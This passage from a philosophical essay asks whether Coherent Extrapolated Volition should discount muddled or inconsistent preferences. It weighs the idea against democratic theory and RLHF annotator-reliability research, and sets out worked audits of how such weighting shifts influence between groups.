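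A discount for muddle differs in kind from a bonus for wisdom because it applies to a preference rather than a person. If someone contradicts himself about bananas, the AI gives less weight to his preferences about bananas but not to his preferences about torture. A bonus for wisdom would increase the weight of both. The AI can also detect a contradiction without deciding what is good, but it would need to decide what is good to identify kindness.

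How much this difference matters depends on whether the same people are muddled about most things. Suppose a clear preference has a weight of 0.9 and a muddled one 0.3. Someone muddled on one subject in ten has an average weight of 0.84, and someone muddled on nine in ten has 0.36. Over many decisions, the clearer person counts for 2.3 times as much, which is hard to distinguish from a bonus for thinking clearly.

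The discount also fails the al-Qaeda test. Programmers with fanatical beliefs might be delighted to give extra weight to settled convictions, because theirs are very settled. As another safeguard against self-serving advice, Yudkowsky says he would delete the adviser's name from any advice before reading it. His example is Dennis, an imagined man who thinks he ought to own the world. Deleting the name deals with "give the world to Dennis", but not with "count settled people for more", which a settled person can recommend without naming themselves.

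Weighting by confidence and weighting by coherence assign weight differently, but in both cases the programmers choose a trait and give more say to people who have it. Yudkowsky objected to programmers doing this with wisdom.

### Influence as a side effect

A defender can reply that the extra influence is a side effect of the muddle discount, not deference. Deferring to someone normally means putting their judgement in place of one's own. The discount doesn't do this, because the AI still asks what Ben wants and only gives his answer less weight. Similarly, people who lose an election haven't deferred to the winners.

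A distinction drawn by Estlund, a philosopher critical of rule by experts, supports this reply. Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote him as saying that a democratic majority rules over the minority on any decision, but that using "invidious comparisons" to justify rule by the knowledgeable adds something further. A rule seems to avoid the insult if nobody defends it by calling some people better judges.

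Under the discount, Ben and Cleo defer to Ana about what happens, but nobody has to change their mind. Yudkowsky even writes that a CEV has no moral authority, and that he would be under no obligation to adopt its opinions where it disagreed with him. But the AI would still act on the result. Because Ana's weight of 2.7 exceeds Ben and Cleo's combined 0.6, they have to live with her park whether or not they think she is right about parks.

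The reply also works only until someone measures the effect. A designer who doesn't know that the rule favours reflective people has not decided to favour them. Once the effect has been measured, keeping the rule is a decision, and the designer owes Ben and Cleo a reason. "Your preferences contradict themselves more than Ana's do" compares them with another person, so explaining the rule brings back the invidious comparison. Until someone explains the rule, the people who lose influence have no explanation to object to, which makes their position worse than under an open rule.

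### Whether muddled people have less to satisfy

A better reason to give Ben is that a person with no settled preference has less to satisfy. The man who is muddled about the banana is unhappy whether or not he gets it. Giving his preference more weight would not help him, so it seems reasonable to let someone else decide.

This is right about the banana, but it doesn't justify a discount. If both outcomes leave the man equally unhappy, a rule that counts strength of preference already gives him no weight. A separate discount changes the result only when one outcome is better for the person, and then it gives less weight to something they stood to gain.

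A person with a muddled preference can still have a large stake in the outcome. Take the dam that would supply a city and flood a valley. Suppose it would, on balance, make each of 100 valley residents worse off by 10 units of well-being and each of 400 city dwellers better off by 1. The city dwellers' preference is simple. The residents would resent losing their farms, but would also resent missing the jobs and compensation the dam would bring, so they contradict themselves whenever they are asked what they want.

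| | Valley residents | City dwellers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes only | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | 400 × 1 = 400 | No dam |
| Stakes and muddle discount | 100 × 10 × 0.3 = 300 | 400 × 1 × 0.9 = 360 | Dam |

The residents lose because they are torn, and they may be torn because so much depends on the choice. People are seldom torn about things that hardly affect them. If muddle tends to increase with the stakes, the discount will be heaviest for the people a decision affects most.

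Arbital's article treats weak preferences differently from confused ones. If two people want juice and no kind suits both, it suggests finding one that the first person likes and the second is "meh" about, and flipping a coin to decide who wins. The person who gives way does so because they care little, not because they are confused. For someone with circular tastes in pizza, the article suggests letting them choose their own toppings and making sure the pizza isn't poisoned, or working out what they would ask for if they learned about circular preferences. It says that giving them *your* favourite topping, green peppers, is unhelpful. But if two people must share a pizza and the AI gives less weight to the one with circular tastes, that person gets the other's favourite topping.

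The example also shows that a person's muddle can be narrow. Someone whose preferences among onions, pineapple and mushrooms are circular still clearly prefers any of them to poison. Discounting all their preferences about pizza would weaken their vote against poison too.

The defence works better for spread than for muddle. If a person's extrapolated preference could go either way, there may be no wish yet for the AI to satisfy. But when the course of humanity as a whole is unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants CEV to leave options open and wait for the decision. Waiting preserves the undecided person's say, whereas a discount leaves the decision to people who have already made up their minds. The AI has to act without the undecided only when the choice cannot wait.

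### Weight in proportion to what is at stake

Unequal weight can be fair. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that power over any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. On this view, equal votes suit general elections because citizens' stakes in them are roughly equal. A person's religion or place of residence is almost entirely their own concern, so they should decide it alone. If a whole country votes on one village's affairs, everyone has equal power, but people whom the result barely affects can outvote the villagers.

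They argue from equal respect, personal autonomy, and a theorem about weighted voting. The theorem uses a function *f* that rises more slowly as people become better off, such as the square root, so that a gain counts for more if it goes to someone badly off. For each pair of options, each person's vote has a weight equal to how much *f* of their interests differs between the two. If everyone votes for the option that better serves their interests, the option with the higher total of *f* always wins.

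| | Interests under X | Interests under Y | Square roots | Weight and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 100 | 121 | 10 and 11 | 1 for Y |
| Sam | 49 | 56.25 | 7 and 7.5 | 0.5 for Y |
| Paul | 9 | 1 | 3 and 1 | 2 for X |

Y wins by two votes to one if everyone counts equally, but X wins by 2 to 1.5 with the weights. The totals of the square roots also favour X, by 20 to 19.5. Because the weights come from a single score for each option, the weighted votes can't form a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, as ordinary majorities can.

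These grounds give the 2004 rule little support, even though it also gives some people more weight than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by people's interests, and say that feeling strongly about an issue is not enough. Having consistent preferences or a settled philosophy is even further from having a stake in their sense. A preference can be strong and settled and still run against the interests of the person who holds it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention women who openly support decisions that confirm their own subordination, and call such cases particularly difficult.

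Weighting people by their stakes may even favour those who score lower on consistency. In the example, Paul gets the most weight because he is the worst off, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge that their principle can mean giving more power to the poor. In Choi and colleagues' Dutch experiment, people on low incomes scored lower on consistency. Weighting by stakes would tend to raise these people's weight on decisions about money, while weighting by consistency would lower it.

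Brighouse and Fleurbaey also reject weighting by competence, but they don't reject influence that comes from competence. An engineer who convinces other people has more effect on the outcome than they do. This is legitimate if they accepted publicly stated reasons on reflection, because their votes then express their own views. Influence from charisma, reputation, manipulation, threats or bribes is not legitimate. CEV imagines people growing up together through conversation. Priya's greater influence in those conversations would be acceptable if she gave the others good reasons, but not if they were only responding to her fluency. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that they have no way to put this distinction into practice. A weight that the AI attaches to Priya's preference fails their test anyway, because it takes effect without anyone being persuaded.

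For moral competence, they suggest a threshold above which everyone counts equally, because no way of ranking them is publicly acceptable and a low public ranking would hurt people. People below the threshold have power in proportion to their competence, and the rest of their share goes to a trustee who looks after their interests. A young child's stake in a decision therefore still counts in full.

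The muddle discount has no such trustee. When it reduces a resident's weight from 10 to 3, the other 7 are lost, which helps the resident's opponents exactly as much as if they had gained them. This is odd in a scheme like CEV, where the AI has already constructed an obvious trustee, the person's extrapolated self. That self should be able to use the whole share if it is a faithful guide to what the person would want. Any doubt about whether it is faithful is doubt about the AI's prediction, not about how much the person matters.

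Stakes are hard to measure, and philosophers disagree about how to reflect them in the weight of votes. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion is open to serious objections and defend an alternative grounded in personal autonomy. Their dispute is about how to weight votes by what people have at stake, so it doesn't support weighting them by how clearly people think.

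### Rule by the knowledgeable

The oldest argument for giving some people more votes is that they would use them better. John Stuart Mill proposed several votes for every educated person because, in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's summary, the educated understand the issues better and are more able to be impartial. Philosophers now call rule by the knowledgeable *epistocracy*, and its best-known recent defender is Jason Brennan. Its critics were writing about voters, but several of their objections also apply to extrapolated preferences.

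#### What makes you boss?

In Cato Unbound (2006), an online debate magazine, Estlund accepts that some people may know better than others what the law should be, but denies that this entitles them to decide it. He calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *On Bosses* (2006), also in Cato Unbound, he explains that this is a real question that can sometimes be answered satisfactorily. He requires that people's claim to expertise be acceptable to a wide range of reasonable points of view, but it need not be acceptable to everyone, however crazy.

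The economist Bryan Caplan replies in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfying answer than "because there are more of us". He thinks a test of general acceptability comes close to assuming that democracy is right. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that the test doesn't rule out giving some people extra votes.

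Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate* grants that epistocracy seems to fail the acceptability test, but argues that universal suffrage is more unjust, because citizens have a right that anyone with political power over them should be competent. His case rests on the harm that incompetent people do to others when they vote, not on a claim that experts deserve to rule. In a passage that Caplan quotes in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan defines the fallacy as treating expertise as *sufficient* reason for power.

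That argument is serious when applied to present-day elections but much weaker as a defence of the muddle discount, because CEV is supposed to supply the missing knowledge and reasoning before it counts anybody's preference. Someone still torn after that is not ignorant, and may be torn because both sides have a point. Estlund's test, however, applies fully. A person from a tradition that distrusts neat moral systems could reasonably deny that a settled philosophy is a sign of good judgement, and so could a philosopher who had read Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments.

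Landa and Pevnick argue that a well-functioning representative democracy gives power to knowledgeable people while avoiding these objections. Elected officials have more reason than ordinary voters to learn about an issue, because their decisions matter more and they have to answer for them. Citizens choose these officials and can remove them, but they can't choose or remove the people whom the muddle discount favours.

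#### What comes with knowledge

Another objection is that knowledgeable people are not a representative sample of the population. Brennan himself reports in *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020) that, in surveys of basic political knowledge, white people tend to know more than black people, the rich more than the poor, the employed more than the unemployed, and men more than women. Estlund argues that education may bring biases of race or class that cancel out its benefits. Even if the weights were corrected to give each race and class its proper share, educated people might still differ from others in unnoticed ways. He claims only that this worry is reasonable enough to defeat the authority of an educated elite.

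Ingham and Wiens (2021), in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, generalise the objection by distinguishing causation from correlation. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, but people who take them may still be at higher risk than people who don't, because people take them when their risk is high. Similarly, knowledge may improve the vote of anyone who acquires it, even if the people who acquire it still vote worse than the rest.

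One of their cases involves people who follow politics to find support for what they already believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people in 100 are like this and the other 80 are indifferent to politics. Without knowing the facts, the partisans choose the better option 45% of the time and the others 60%. Learning the facts raises anyone's accuracy by 5 percentage points. If 18 of the partisans but only 8 of the others learn the facts and pass a test on them, those who pass are right 54.6% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the whole population. Restricting the vote to those who pass therefore makes it less accurate, even though learning the facts made each of them more accurate.

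Giving settled preferences more weight could favour the same people. Freeder and colleagues found the steadiest opinions among those who know which positions go together, and some of these people may be repeating their party's programme. If the designer uses this weighting to improve accuracy, Ingham and Wiens's objection applies directly. Where people differ about ends, there may be no correct answer for the favoured group to get wrong, but then accuracy can't justify its extra weight.

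Ingham and Wiens don't object to leaving the design of a bridge to engineers. Engineers may differ from other people in race, class or gender, but those differences are unlikely to affect which of two bridges they think will stand. This fits the division between establishing facts and deciding what to do about them, where only people's judgments about the facts get unequal weights.

#### Brennan's simulated voters

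Brennan answers the demographic objection in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018). He argues that a concern for fair procedures doesn't lead to equal votes for all, and that some forms of epistocracy avoid the charge of harming the disadvantaged. In defence of the other forms, he argues that voters do not, on average, vote in their own interest, so a privileged electorate need not favour the privileged.

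One of the forms he considers resembles CEV. In "Government by Simulated Oracle", officials survey people's preferences, demographic characteristics and political knowledge, then calculate what the same population would want if everyone had a perfect knowledge score. Nobody loses their vote, and each demographic group keeps its share.

Ingham and Wiens ask why, among people of the same race, class and gender, some get perfect scores and others don't. The reason might be ambition, personality or a taste for political argument, and any of these could also affect what people want. The simulation would then give everyone the preferences of ambitious or argumentative people, and we would mistake the change for an effect of knowledge. CEV would avoid this if the AI worked out how Fred himself would change as he learned, but not if it had learned to predict an informed Fred from informed people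 who otherwise resemble him.

Brennan also likes a lottery devised by the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra. Citizens chosen at random can learn about the issues, and those who take part may vote. If everyone chosen takes part, the voters differ from the public only in what they have learned. Brennan adds an exam at the end, and Ingham and Wiens show that this brings the bias back, because some kinds of people will pass more easily than others. CEV without a muddle discount is like the original lottery, except that it educates everybody. Adding the discount is like adding the exam, because the AI helps everyone think their wishes through and then gives less weight to those whose wishes still conflict.

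*Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* replies that the same reasoning produces objections to democracy, since the people whom universal suffrage empowers may also have traits that lead them to vote badly. Ingham and Wiens can accept much of this, because they claim only that there is no reason to expect knowledgeable voters to make better decisions. Their argument removes a reason for unequal weights, but equal weights still need their own justification. One possible justification is that everyone the AI affects has a claim to be counted, and whoever wants to reduce someone's share should have to show why.

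### Approval by the people a rule favours

CEV's extrapolated people can rewrite the rule that combines their preferences, so they can abolish the weighting if they think it unfair. But the AI must count their first decision by some rule, and if that rule already contains the weighting, the people it favours have extra influence over whether to keep it. A decision to keep it may therefore not show that it is fair, even though the extrapolated people would know more and reason better than any present-day critic.

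Suppose everyone the rule favours votes to keep it and everyone else votes to abolish it. If each favoured person has *r* times the weight of an unfavoured person, the rule survives when the favoured share of the population is above 1/(1 + *r*). If abolition needs two-thirds of the total weight, the favoured can block it with a share above 1/(1 + 2*r*).

| Weight of a favoured person relative to others | Share needed to keep the rule, simple majority | Share needed to keep the rule, two-thirds needed to abolish |
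|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal first vote) | 50% | 33% |
| 1.3 | 43% | 28% |
| 3 | 25% | 14% |
| 9 | 10% | 5% |

The education gap in Choi and colleagues' experiment produced a ratio of 1.3 under a mild penalty for inconsistency. The weights of 2.7 and 0.3 give a ratio of 9, which would let just over a tenth of humanity keep the rule against everyone else's wishes.

Supporters of the rule can be a minority and still hold most of the weight, even if both groups are split. Suppose 20% of people are favoured, each with nine times the weight of anyone else, and that 70% of them and 20% of the others want to keep the rule. Only 30% of people support it, but they hold 55% of the weight. Brennan's point about voters suggests that these supporters needn't be selfish. People who have spent years making their views consistent may sincerely believe that consistent views deserve more attention.

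Weighting the first vote matters when the people the rule favours support it, the rest oppose it, and the favoured group's share is between the figure in the table and 50%. In that case, their approval is also the weakest evidence that the rule is fair. The weighting makes no difference if nearly everyone agrees about the rule, if the favoured people reject their advantage (as Yudkowsky presumably would), if they are too few to keep the rule even with their extra weight, or if they are already a majority.

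The 2004 rule would make abolition even harder, because muddle and distance weaken a "yes" more than a "no". If the AI treats abolishing the existing rule as a change, people with low weights need a "yes" to achieve it, and their "yes" counts for less than their "no". For rules that resist their own replacement, Yudkowsky suggests letting a "sufficiently strong win" rewrite the starting procedure. This helps people with low weights only if the AI measures the win by counting each person equally.

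Self-approval also cannot show which rule is better. In the case where 20% of people are favoured and 30% support the rule, a weighted first vote keeps the weighting and an equal first vote removes it, so each rule wins the vote held under it. Yudkowsky expects that different starting points might lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard, and writes "okay. Whatever", as long as humanity ends up in a Nice Place to Live. That is reasonable if the end points are about equally good for everyone, but these two differ in who has power, and the programmers choose between them when they write the first rule.

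An equal first vote removes the circularity if three conditions hold. A simple majority must be enough to change the rule, since a higher threshold would favour whatever rule the programmers installed. The AI must count each extrapolated preference about the rule at full weight, even if the person is muddled about much else. And the preferences must not already reflect unequal influence. If Nadia has worn Omar down during their imagined years together, he will vote with her, and counting their votes equally won't help him.

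People could also agree on the first rule before anyone knows what the AI will find. Arbital's article imagines Alice trying to persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn that an AI should follow her extrapolated volition rather than Bob's. She would have to convince them that hers was more likely to agree with theirs, and the article suggests that extrapolating everyone is the obvious thing to settle on instead. Similarly, Carol has reason to accept less weight for her own muddled wishes only if she expects the people with clear wishes to want what she would want. If she already knows that her wishes often conflict, she has good reason to insist on equal weights.

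Even an equal first vote protects only a majority. If 80% of people have clear preferences and 20% do not, the 80% can vote to discount the rest. Yudkowsky accepts a similar possibility, in which a selfish 80% of humanity votes to disenfranchise a kinder 20%. He refuses to prevent it by writing a list of rights into the starting procedure. He thinks he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong, and that fixing the outcome in advance would itself be taking over the world. He would rely at most on a "Last Judge", who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. The judge could stop an AI that had approved the discount, but could not restore the votes of the discounted 20%.

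## How to test a rule and limit the effect

A designer can find out whom a rule favours before adopting it. An audit takes five steps: list every point where a preference can lose weight, compute each group's influence per head, run the swap test, vary the scale and the discount, and separate the effect of strength from that of consistency. Researchers who train AI models on human feedback already use rules that need such an audit, and their papers provide most of the practical evidence.

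### List the points where a preference can lose weight

The weighting formula rarely contains all of the weighting. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, train language models on pairs of answers that several annotators have compared. In their method, a preference can lose weight in five ways:

- The method reduces each annotator's judgement to a vote for one answer, a vote for the other or a tie, so a strong preference counts for no more than a slight one.
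- It estimates annotators' reliability and the "true" preferences together, so people who often depart from the consensus get low scores.
- It drops every pair for which the likeliest true preference is a tie.
- It ignores votes for a tie when measuring how far annotators agree about a pair.
- It makes the model learn less from pairs on which reliable annotators disagree.

Only the reliability score looks like a weight on people, so an auditor who checked nothing else would miss the rest.

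Researchers can also exclude some people's preferences before applying any weighting formula. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked people to compare possible results of the American system for allocating donor hearts. They needed about 40 answers from each person to learn how much that person cared about six goals, such as survival on the waiting list. Twenty-six people finished. The others stopped after 8.3 questions on average, and the researchers removed them from the study. If people with more schooling or more spare time are more likely to finish, the removal favours them, even though everyone who remains counts equally.

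The method also matched 82.3% of later choices by the 13 participants who had explained their answers in words, compared with 76% to 80% for all 26, depending on how ties are counted. A difference that small could be chance, but auditors should look for gaps like this because, if real, they would favour articulate people.

For a rule like CEV, the list would include whose preferences to extrapolate; the discounts for muddle, spread and distance; the scale for measuring strength of preference; people's influence on one another as they grow up together; and the majority needed to change the rule.

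### Compute influence per head

Suppose 100 people must choose between X and Y. Twenty are capable people who all want X and have a coherence score of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other eighty score 0.6 and are divided between X and Y.

If each person's weight equals their score, the twenty have 18 of the 66 units of weight, or 27%, although they are 20% of the people. Each of them counts 1.5 times as much as each of the eighty. If the rule squares the score, the twenty have 36% of the weight, and each counts 2.25 times as much.

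The auditor should define the groups by a separate measure of capability, such as education or a reasoning test. Dividing people by the score itself would guarantee a gap without showing whether capable people benefit. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that very narrow groups may contain too few people for a reliable estimate.

*Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) notes that a voter's power need not be proportional to their weight and also depends on the majority required. In the example, if a decision needs two-thirds of the weight, squaring the scores gives the twenty 36%, which is enough to block any decision. With 27%, they would need allies to do so.

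If a system is too complicated for such arithmetic, the auditor can change people's preferences and observe the result. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (2019) measures a voter's power by the probability that a random change in their preferences changes the outcome, scaled so that a dictator scores 1 and someone with no effect scores 0. For reward models, *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how much a single comparison affects the model's errors on a chosen set of test comparisons.

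Adding up such estimates can give the wrong total for a group. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that two nearly identical training examples may each look highly influential, although adding both has about the same effect as adding one. Retraining the model without the whole group checks the total directly.

Even removing a group can fail to reveal its influence. Suppose weights equal scores, the twenty all want X, and 40% of the eighty want Y while the rest want X. X wins by 46.8 to 19.2, and would still win without the twenty, by 28.8 to 19.2. But if the twenty all wanted Y instead, Y would win by 37.2 to 28.8. An auditor should therefore try changing a group's preferences as well as removing the group.

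The auditor also has to decide which outcome to measure. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that influence scores are meaningful only relative to a clearly specified measure of success. If success means accurate prediction, the scores don't measure who gets what they want. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), which studies how well alignment methods serve people's average utility, leaves open how to measure fairness.

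### Run the swap test

Suppose 60 of the eighty want Y, so that Y has 60 supporters and X has 40. With squared scores, X wins by 23.4 to 21.6. If the twenty capable people trade views with twenty of Y's supporters, and everyone keeps their own score, Y wins by 30.6 to 14.4. Each option still has the same number of supporters, so the result depends on who holds which view. Trading views one for one is a useful test when groups differ in size, because a rule that counts everyone equally will always pass it.

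A single swap can miss the effect. If weights equal the unsquared scores, Y wins before and after the swap. The auditor should therefore find the level of support at which the result changes.

| Weight of each person | Share of the eighty Y needs if the twenty want X | Share of the eighty Y needs if the twenty want Y |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | More than 62.5% (50 supporters in all) | More than 37.5% (50 in all) |
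| Score | More than 68.75% (55 in all) | More than 31.25% (45 in all) |
| Score squared | More than 78.1% (62.5 in all) | More than 21.9% (37.5 in all) |

With equal votes, Y needs more than 50 supporters whichever side the twenty are on. With squared scores, it needs 63 if the twenty oppose it and 38 if they support it, so the rule gives the twenty an advantage of 25 people.

The table also contains a standard measure of voting power. The twenty decide the outcome whenever support among the eighty falls between the two thresholds. If every level of support is equally likely, this happens 25% of the time with equal votes, 37.5% with scores as weights and 56% with squared scores. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the International Monetary Fund, gives a formula that leads to the same figures. When one large voter has a share *w* of the weight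 and faces very many small voters, its Shapley–Shubik index of power is *w*/(1 − *w*). The twenty have 25% under equal votes because they always agree with one another, so only the increase above 25% is due to the weighting.

Another common measure, the Banzhaf index, would show little of the increase. It is calculated as if each of the eighty chose by tossing a coin. They would then usually split almost evenly, so the twenty would decide the outcome about 97% of the time even with equal votes, and weighting could add at most another 3 percentage points.

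The test assumes that a score depends on the person rather than the view. But some views may be easier to hold consistently. The valley residents who were torn about the dam might have clear preferences about everything else. If people swapped views and the scores moved with the views, the same option would win before and after, and the rule would favour simple views rather than capable people. The auditor can tell which is happening by comparing the same people's scores on different subjects.

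A designer who cannot inspect an AI's rule can examine the AI's choices. An AI that treats Ana and Ben alike should value 10 units of benefit for Ana and 5 for Ben the same as the reverse. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) gives an efficient way to check whether a set of observed choices fits a preference with this kind of symmetry. But the benefits must already be on a common scale, so the check can't show whether that scale is fair.

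### Vary the scale and the discount

If the twenty capable people all favour X, Y needs support from 50% + (12.5% × *r*) of the eighty, where *r* is the weight of one capable person relative to one of the eighty. Cubing the scores makes *r* about 3.4 and raises the threshold to 92%. Once *r* reaches 4, Y cannot win even if all eighty want it. The exponential formula from Collins and colleagues, with a penalty β of 10, would make *r* about 20. All these rules use the same two scores, so in this example the choice of formula matters more than the gap between the groups.

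Researchers also use different scales for strength. *MPO* (2025), which combines several sets of preferences into one model, says some papers subtract the lowest score in each set from every score in that set, and others measure each score in standard deviations from the mean. It uses a different method, taken from earlier research. It describes the choice of scale as particularly important for rules that protect whoever is worst off, since those rules must compare one set of scores with another.

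Zilberstein and colleagues scale each person's weights on the six goals in two ways, so that either the weights or their squares add up to 1. Both scales give the same ranking of outcomes for any one person, so the choice matters only when someone averages across people. A person who cares about a single goal then outweighs a person who cares equally about all six by 6 to 1 on that goal under the first scale, and by about 2.4 to 1 under the second. Zilberstein and colleagues use the first scale when they average. A full audit would repeat the average with the second scale and report whether the chosen policy changes.

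In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) varied the discount on real data, using ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful various requests to an AI were. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, so the removal made the group's judgement stricter.

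The scale may explain part of this pattern. Two ratings count as inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points, and someone who rates everything close to 100 has less room for such a gap. Even so, a designer who planned to remove these annotators would need to know that doing so would shift the group's verdicts in one direction.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether demographic, ideological, psychological or behavioural traits predicted inconsistency. The traits explained almost none of it, although small effects remain possible. In this case, a discount for inconsistency would have changed the result without clearly favouring an identifiable group. An auditor should therefore look for changes in the outcome even if educated and less educated people have the same average weight.

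### Separate strength from consistency

Suppose each of the twenty also cares twice as much about the choice as each of the eighty. The auditor can run the rule with both adjustments, with each alone, and with neither.

| Adjustment | Share of the eighty Y needs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 62.5% |
| Consistency only | 68.75% |
| Strength only | 75% |
| Both | 87.5% |

The two adjustments together raise the threshold by 25 percentage points. Strength adds 12.5 points if the auditor applies it first and 18.75 if the auditor applies it second. Its fair share is the average, about 15.6 points, which leaves 9.4 for consistency. A designer who wants to protect people with a lot at stake can defend the strength adjustment and still drop the consistency adjustment. If 80% of the eighty want Y, dropping the consistency adjustment is enough to change the winner from X to Y.

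This calculation needs a measure of preference strength that doesn't depend on how consistently people choose an option, because weak preferences and noisy choices both make people less consistent. The auditor could ask people what they would give up to get their way, then repeat some questions to measure noise separately.

### Compare the remedies

Researchers have tried several of the remedies, though usually to improve data or models and not to limit the influence of capable people. In the table, the twenty want X, and the rule without a remedy squares the scores.

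| Remedy | Share of the eighty Y needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | |
| Equal total influence per person | 62.5% on a single question | Tried |
| Inconsistency as uncertainty, averaging people's choices | 100%, and then Y only ties | Tried |
| Inconsistency as uncertainty, correcting for errors | 62.5% if the error rates are right | Proposed |
| Noise estimated separately for each person | 62.5% if the estimates are right | Tried, usually by comparing people with a consensus |
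| Minimum weight of half the highest | 75% | Similar limits tried |
| Consistency only decides when to leave a matter open | 62.5%, but the AI waits up to 78.1% | Partly tried |
| Equal first vote on the rule | 62.5% to abolish the weighting | Proposed |

#### Equal total influence

Zilberstein and colleagues gave the same total weight to each person who finished, then took the average. This prevents anyone from gaining more total influence through stronger feelings or steadier answers. But a person with far more at stake also gets no more total weight than anyone else, and people with narrow concerns still outweigh others on those concerns. The method also doesn't guarantee that a minority wins its share of disputes, as Feffer and colleagues showed for averaged preferences. Feffer and colleagues discuss medians as an alternative, partly because a median is harder to manipulate with exaggerated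 reports.

A designer could also keep the muddle discount but return the lost weight to the same person. Suppose one person is muddled on nine subjects out of ten, with a weight of 0.3 on each of those and 0.9 on the tenth. Someone with clear preferences has 0.9 on all ten, a total of 9. Scaling the first person's weights up to the same total gives them 0.75 on each muddled subject and 2.25 on the clear one. The influence they lose through muddle then shifts to subjects on which they know what they want, instead of to their opponents. But they could become very powerful on a subject they hardly care about.

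#### Inconsistency as uncertainty

Treating inconsistency as uncertainty can reduce someone's influence more than giving them a smaller vote, although it sounds gentler. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines a population's preference as the average of each person's probability of choosing an option. Suppose the scores in the example are the probabilities that people choose what they really want. Each of the twenty then has four times the influence of each of the eighty, just as under the 2*p* − 1 weights, so Y can do no better than tie, even if all eighty want it.

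To avoid this, the AI has to correct each group's choices for that group's error rate, as in the earlier example of steady and unsteady people. This takes many questions. With one answer from each of the eighty, the AI's estimate of the share who want Y would typically be wrong by about 27 percentage points. Ten independent answers from each would reduce the error to about 9 points.

#### Noise estimated for each person

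An AI can estimate how each person uses a rating scale and how noisy their answers are. *PEBS* (2026) corrects for annotators who stretch or compress a 0 to 100 scale, because a model that pools their ratings fits an average rater who matches none of them.

Estimating reliability is riskier, since many methods judge people by how much they agree with everyone else. *RE-PO* (2025) lowers an annotator's reliability when their answers conflict with the preferences the model is learning. Even if the starting estimate of annotators' reliability is 95% or 99%, a sincere dissenter can lose weight. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead gives each comparison its own reliability, so someone who hesitates on one subject doesn't automatically lose weight on others. But it depends on most comparisons being reliable, and it penalises the minority that don't fit.

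The alternative is to check whether each person answers the same question the same way twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's questions, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that 5% repetition would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. This method doesn't penalise people who consistently disagree with others, but it still can't distinguish indifference from carelessness.

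Too little data can also make someone look unreliable. In one of the two datasets that Huang and colleagues used, the annotators with extremely low reliability scores were mainly people who had judged very few pairs. A designer who used such scores as weights would penalise people for providing little data.

#### A minimum weight

A minimum weight limits the damage from bad estimates. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a dataset of clinicians' judgements about mental healthcare, keeps one of each annotator's fitted parameters between 0.5 and 2. This preserves most of the differences between annotators and prevents the model from using extreme values to account for contradictions. *E³mo-Bench* (2026) sets a softer limit by initially assuming that annotators are fairly reliable, so a few answers cannot push anyone's score to an extreme.

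Huang and colleagues' method similarly limits how much a comparison can be discounted. If five equally reliable annotators split three to two, the comparison's raw weight is 0.03, while a unanimous comparison has a raw weight of 1. The method adjusts these weights to 0.51 and 0.88. In their tests, a model trained with the adjusted weights did better on a standard benchmark than one trained with the raw weights, so limiting the discount need not make the model worse.

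A minimum weight leaves some of the advantage in place, and somebody has to choose the number. The minimum should apply to a person's final weight, because three discounts that can each halve a weight can together reduce it to an eighth. It also preserves some weight for people who answer at random, which adds noise but doesn't favour either side on average.

#### Leaving matters open

An AI could count everyone equally and use consistency only to decide whether to wait. In the example, it might wait whenever weighting people by their squared scores would change the winner. That happens if between 62.5% and 78.1% of the eighty want Y. The twenty could then delay Y, but they couldn't impose X on a majority that wants Y.

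That limits the effect only if waiting is neutral. If X is the status quo, waiting keeps X in place, which is the result squared scores would have produced. Capable people would therefore keep their advantage whenever they defended the status quo. Waiting also lets muddled people delay a decision that others urgently need.

Huang and colleagues' method is similar. It treats 29% of the pairs in one dataset and 32% in the other as ties, compared with 12% in each under a simple count of votes, and drops them. But the trained model still has to answer questions like those in the dropped pairs, and it does so using what it learned from the rest, so preferences about other questions settle the matter instead of leaving it open. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest letting annotators answer "unsure" and making the model more cautious where its estimates are uncertain, which would come closer to waiting.

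#### An equal first vote

If people first voted, with equal votes, on whether to use the weighting, they could reject it before it affected them. If the twenty all voted to keep squared scores, abolishing the scores would take more than 62.5% of the other eighty, compared with 78.1% in a weighted vote. The equal vote would take the AI little extra work, but it would protect people only if they formed a majority, and it would come too late if their imagined development had already given some of them more influence over others.

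### What the test cannot show about extrapolated preferences

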